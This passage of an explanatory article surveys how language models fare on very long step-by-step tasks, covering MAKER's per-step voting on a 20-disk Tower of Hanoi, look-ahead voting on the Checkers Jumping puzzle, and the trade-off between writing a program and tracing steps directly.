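Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) produced the correct one. If errors were independent, this would mean about one mistake per 400 calls. But the 62% rate overstates the model's reliability, because it excludes another 71 runs on the same provider's servers that produced no code. Those runs looped, stopped early or were unfinished development runs. On a second provider's servers, the same model never produced a correct code.

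The errors weren't spread evenly. The most common one was putting the four numbers back in the wrong order after a round. Seven long runs skipped rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did, and independent errors would not repeatedly skip the same eight rounds.

Pai and Xian found that the model needs access to its own earlier reasoning. When the system removed this reasoning between calls, the success rate fell sharply. Putting the identical text into the visible part of the conversation didn't help, and runs usually failed within 12 to 24 steps. This is consistent with the Turing machine experiment, where history also helped, but the effect of the text's position suggests that the model relies on the format used in training.

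In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the exact tools. It computed each operation three times, and the majority answer was used. This copy often noticed and fixed its own arithmetic mistakes while reasoning, and voting removed most of the rest. Even when a program corrected every arithmetic mistake, runs still failed if the first copy had passed on a wrong number.

### A million steps with voting

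In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and made a separate call for every move. Each call received the solution strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position.

Errors of about one in a thousand would have ruined such a run, so their system, called MAKER, samples several answers for each step. It accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

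1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Each additional vote of lead multiplies the chance of a wrong decision by roughly (1 − p)/p. For 1,048,575 steps, the chance of a perfect run is:

| Required lead k | Error rate of 1 in 1,000 | Error rate of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 99.9999% | 98.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of k = 3 votes, which takes more than three million calls. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps s, in proportion to s · ln s, because the necessary lead grows with ln s. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one vote larger.

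Short calls are essential to this voting. If a call covers m steps, its vote counts only when all m are right, so the cost rises roughly in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where p is the probability that a single step is right. With p = 0.99, calls of 100 steps cost about 2.7 times as much as single steps, and calls of 1,000 steps about 23,000 times as much.

The outside program stores the position between calls, counts the votes, runs a preset number of steps and gives every call the strategy, which people had put into the prompt. It also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, because the model was wrong more often in both cases. The model computes the moves, but it never has to keep its place in a long text or find an earlier write, which are the hard parts of a trace in the theory. The run shows that a model can apply one rule reliably when a program handles everything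 else.

Voting also works better when errors are independent between samples. If they were independent, an error rate of one in a thousand would make the first two votes both wrong at about one step in the whole run. Meyerson and colleagues saw many more such steps when they accepted long or badly formatted answers, and discarding those answers removed some of the excess. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

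### Steps that voting can't fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If the right answer has probability 0.4 at some step, voting until one answer leads by 3 votes picks it 23% of the time. With a required lead of 10 votes, this falls to 2%, so requiring a larger lead makes errors more likely.

In the puzzle Checkers Jumping, two rows of n coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that most moves had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few. The hard moves differed between models.

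Their remedy is to look ahead. If the votes on a move disagree, the model writes the next eight moves from the current position, and again from the position before it, and the system counts what these sequences propose for the disputed move. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. The table shows how many of GPT-5.2's runs solved the whole puzzle, in percent:

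| n | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, the model nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 pieces a side and never with 15, so the length of the run can't determine whether it succeeds. A systematic error on one move is enough to make the model fail every time at a given size. Looking ahead restores some of the context that single-step calls remove, and GPT-5.2 used it well. If its first move in a sequence was right, the following ones tended to be right too.

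### Writing a program instead

For the Tower of Hanoi, a model can also write a short program and let a computer run it. Lawsen asked several models for a Lua function that solves 15 disks, and they succeeded with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable percentage. Their answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, while writing out all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. Writing a program is more reliable because the model's chance of a mistake depends on the length of the program, which is the same for 15 disks as for 50, and the computer runs the program with practically no errors.

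Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out the steps itself, and that tools would defeat this purpose because models have probably seen standard solutions to these puzzles. Both results can be right, because a model may know an algorithm well enough to write it down and still be unable to execute it over hundreds of steps.

Running a program on a computer can also give wrong answers, because the program may have a bug. In *DuET* (2026), a model predicts the correct output for a test of a programming problem, either by writing code that a computer runs or by writing pseudocode and tracing it step by step itself. Tracing was often more accurate for runs of up to about 100 steps, but its mistakes accumulated in longer runs. The measurements come from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024. Newer models write and trace code better, so the length at which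 running code becomes more accurate has probably changed.
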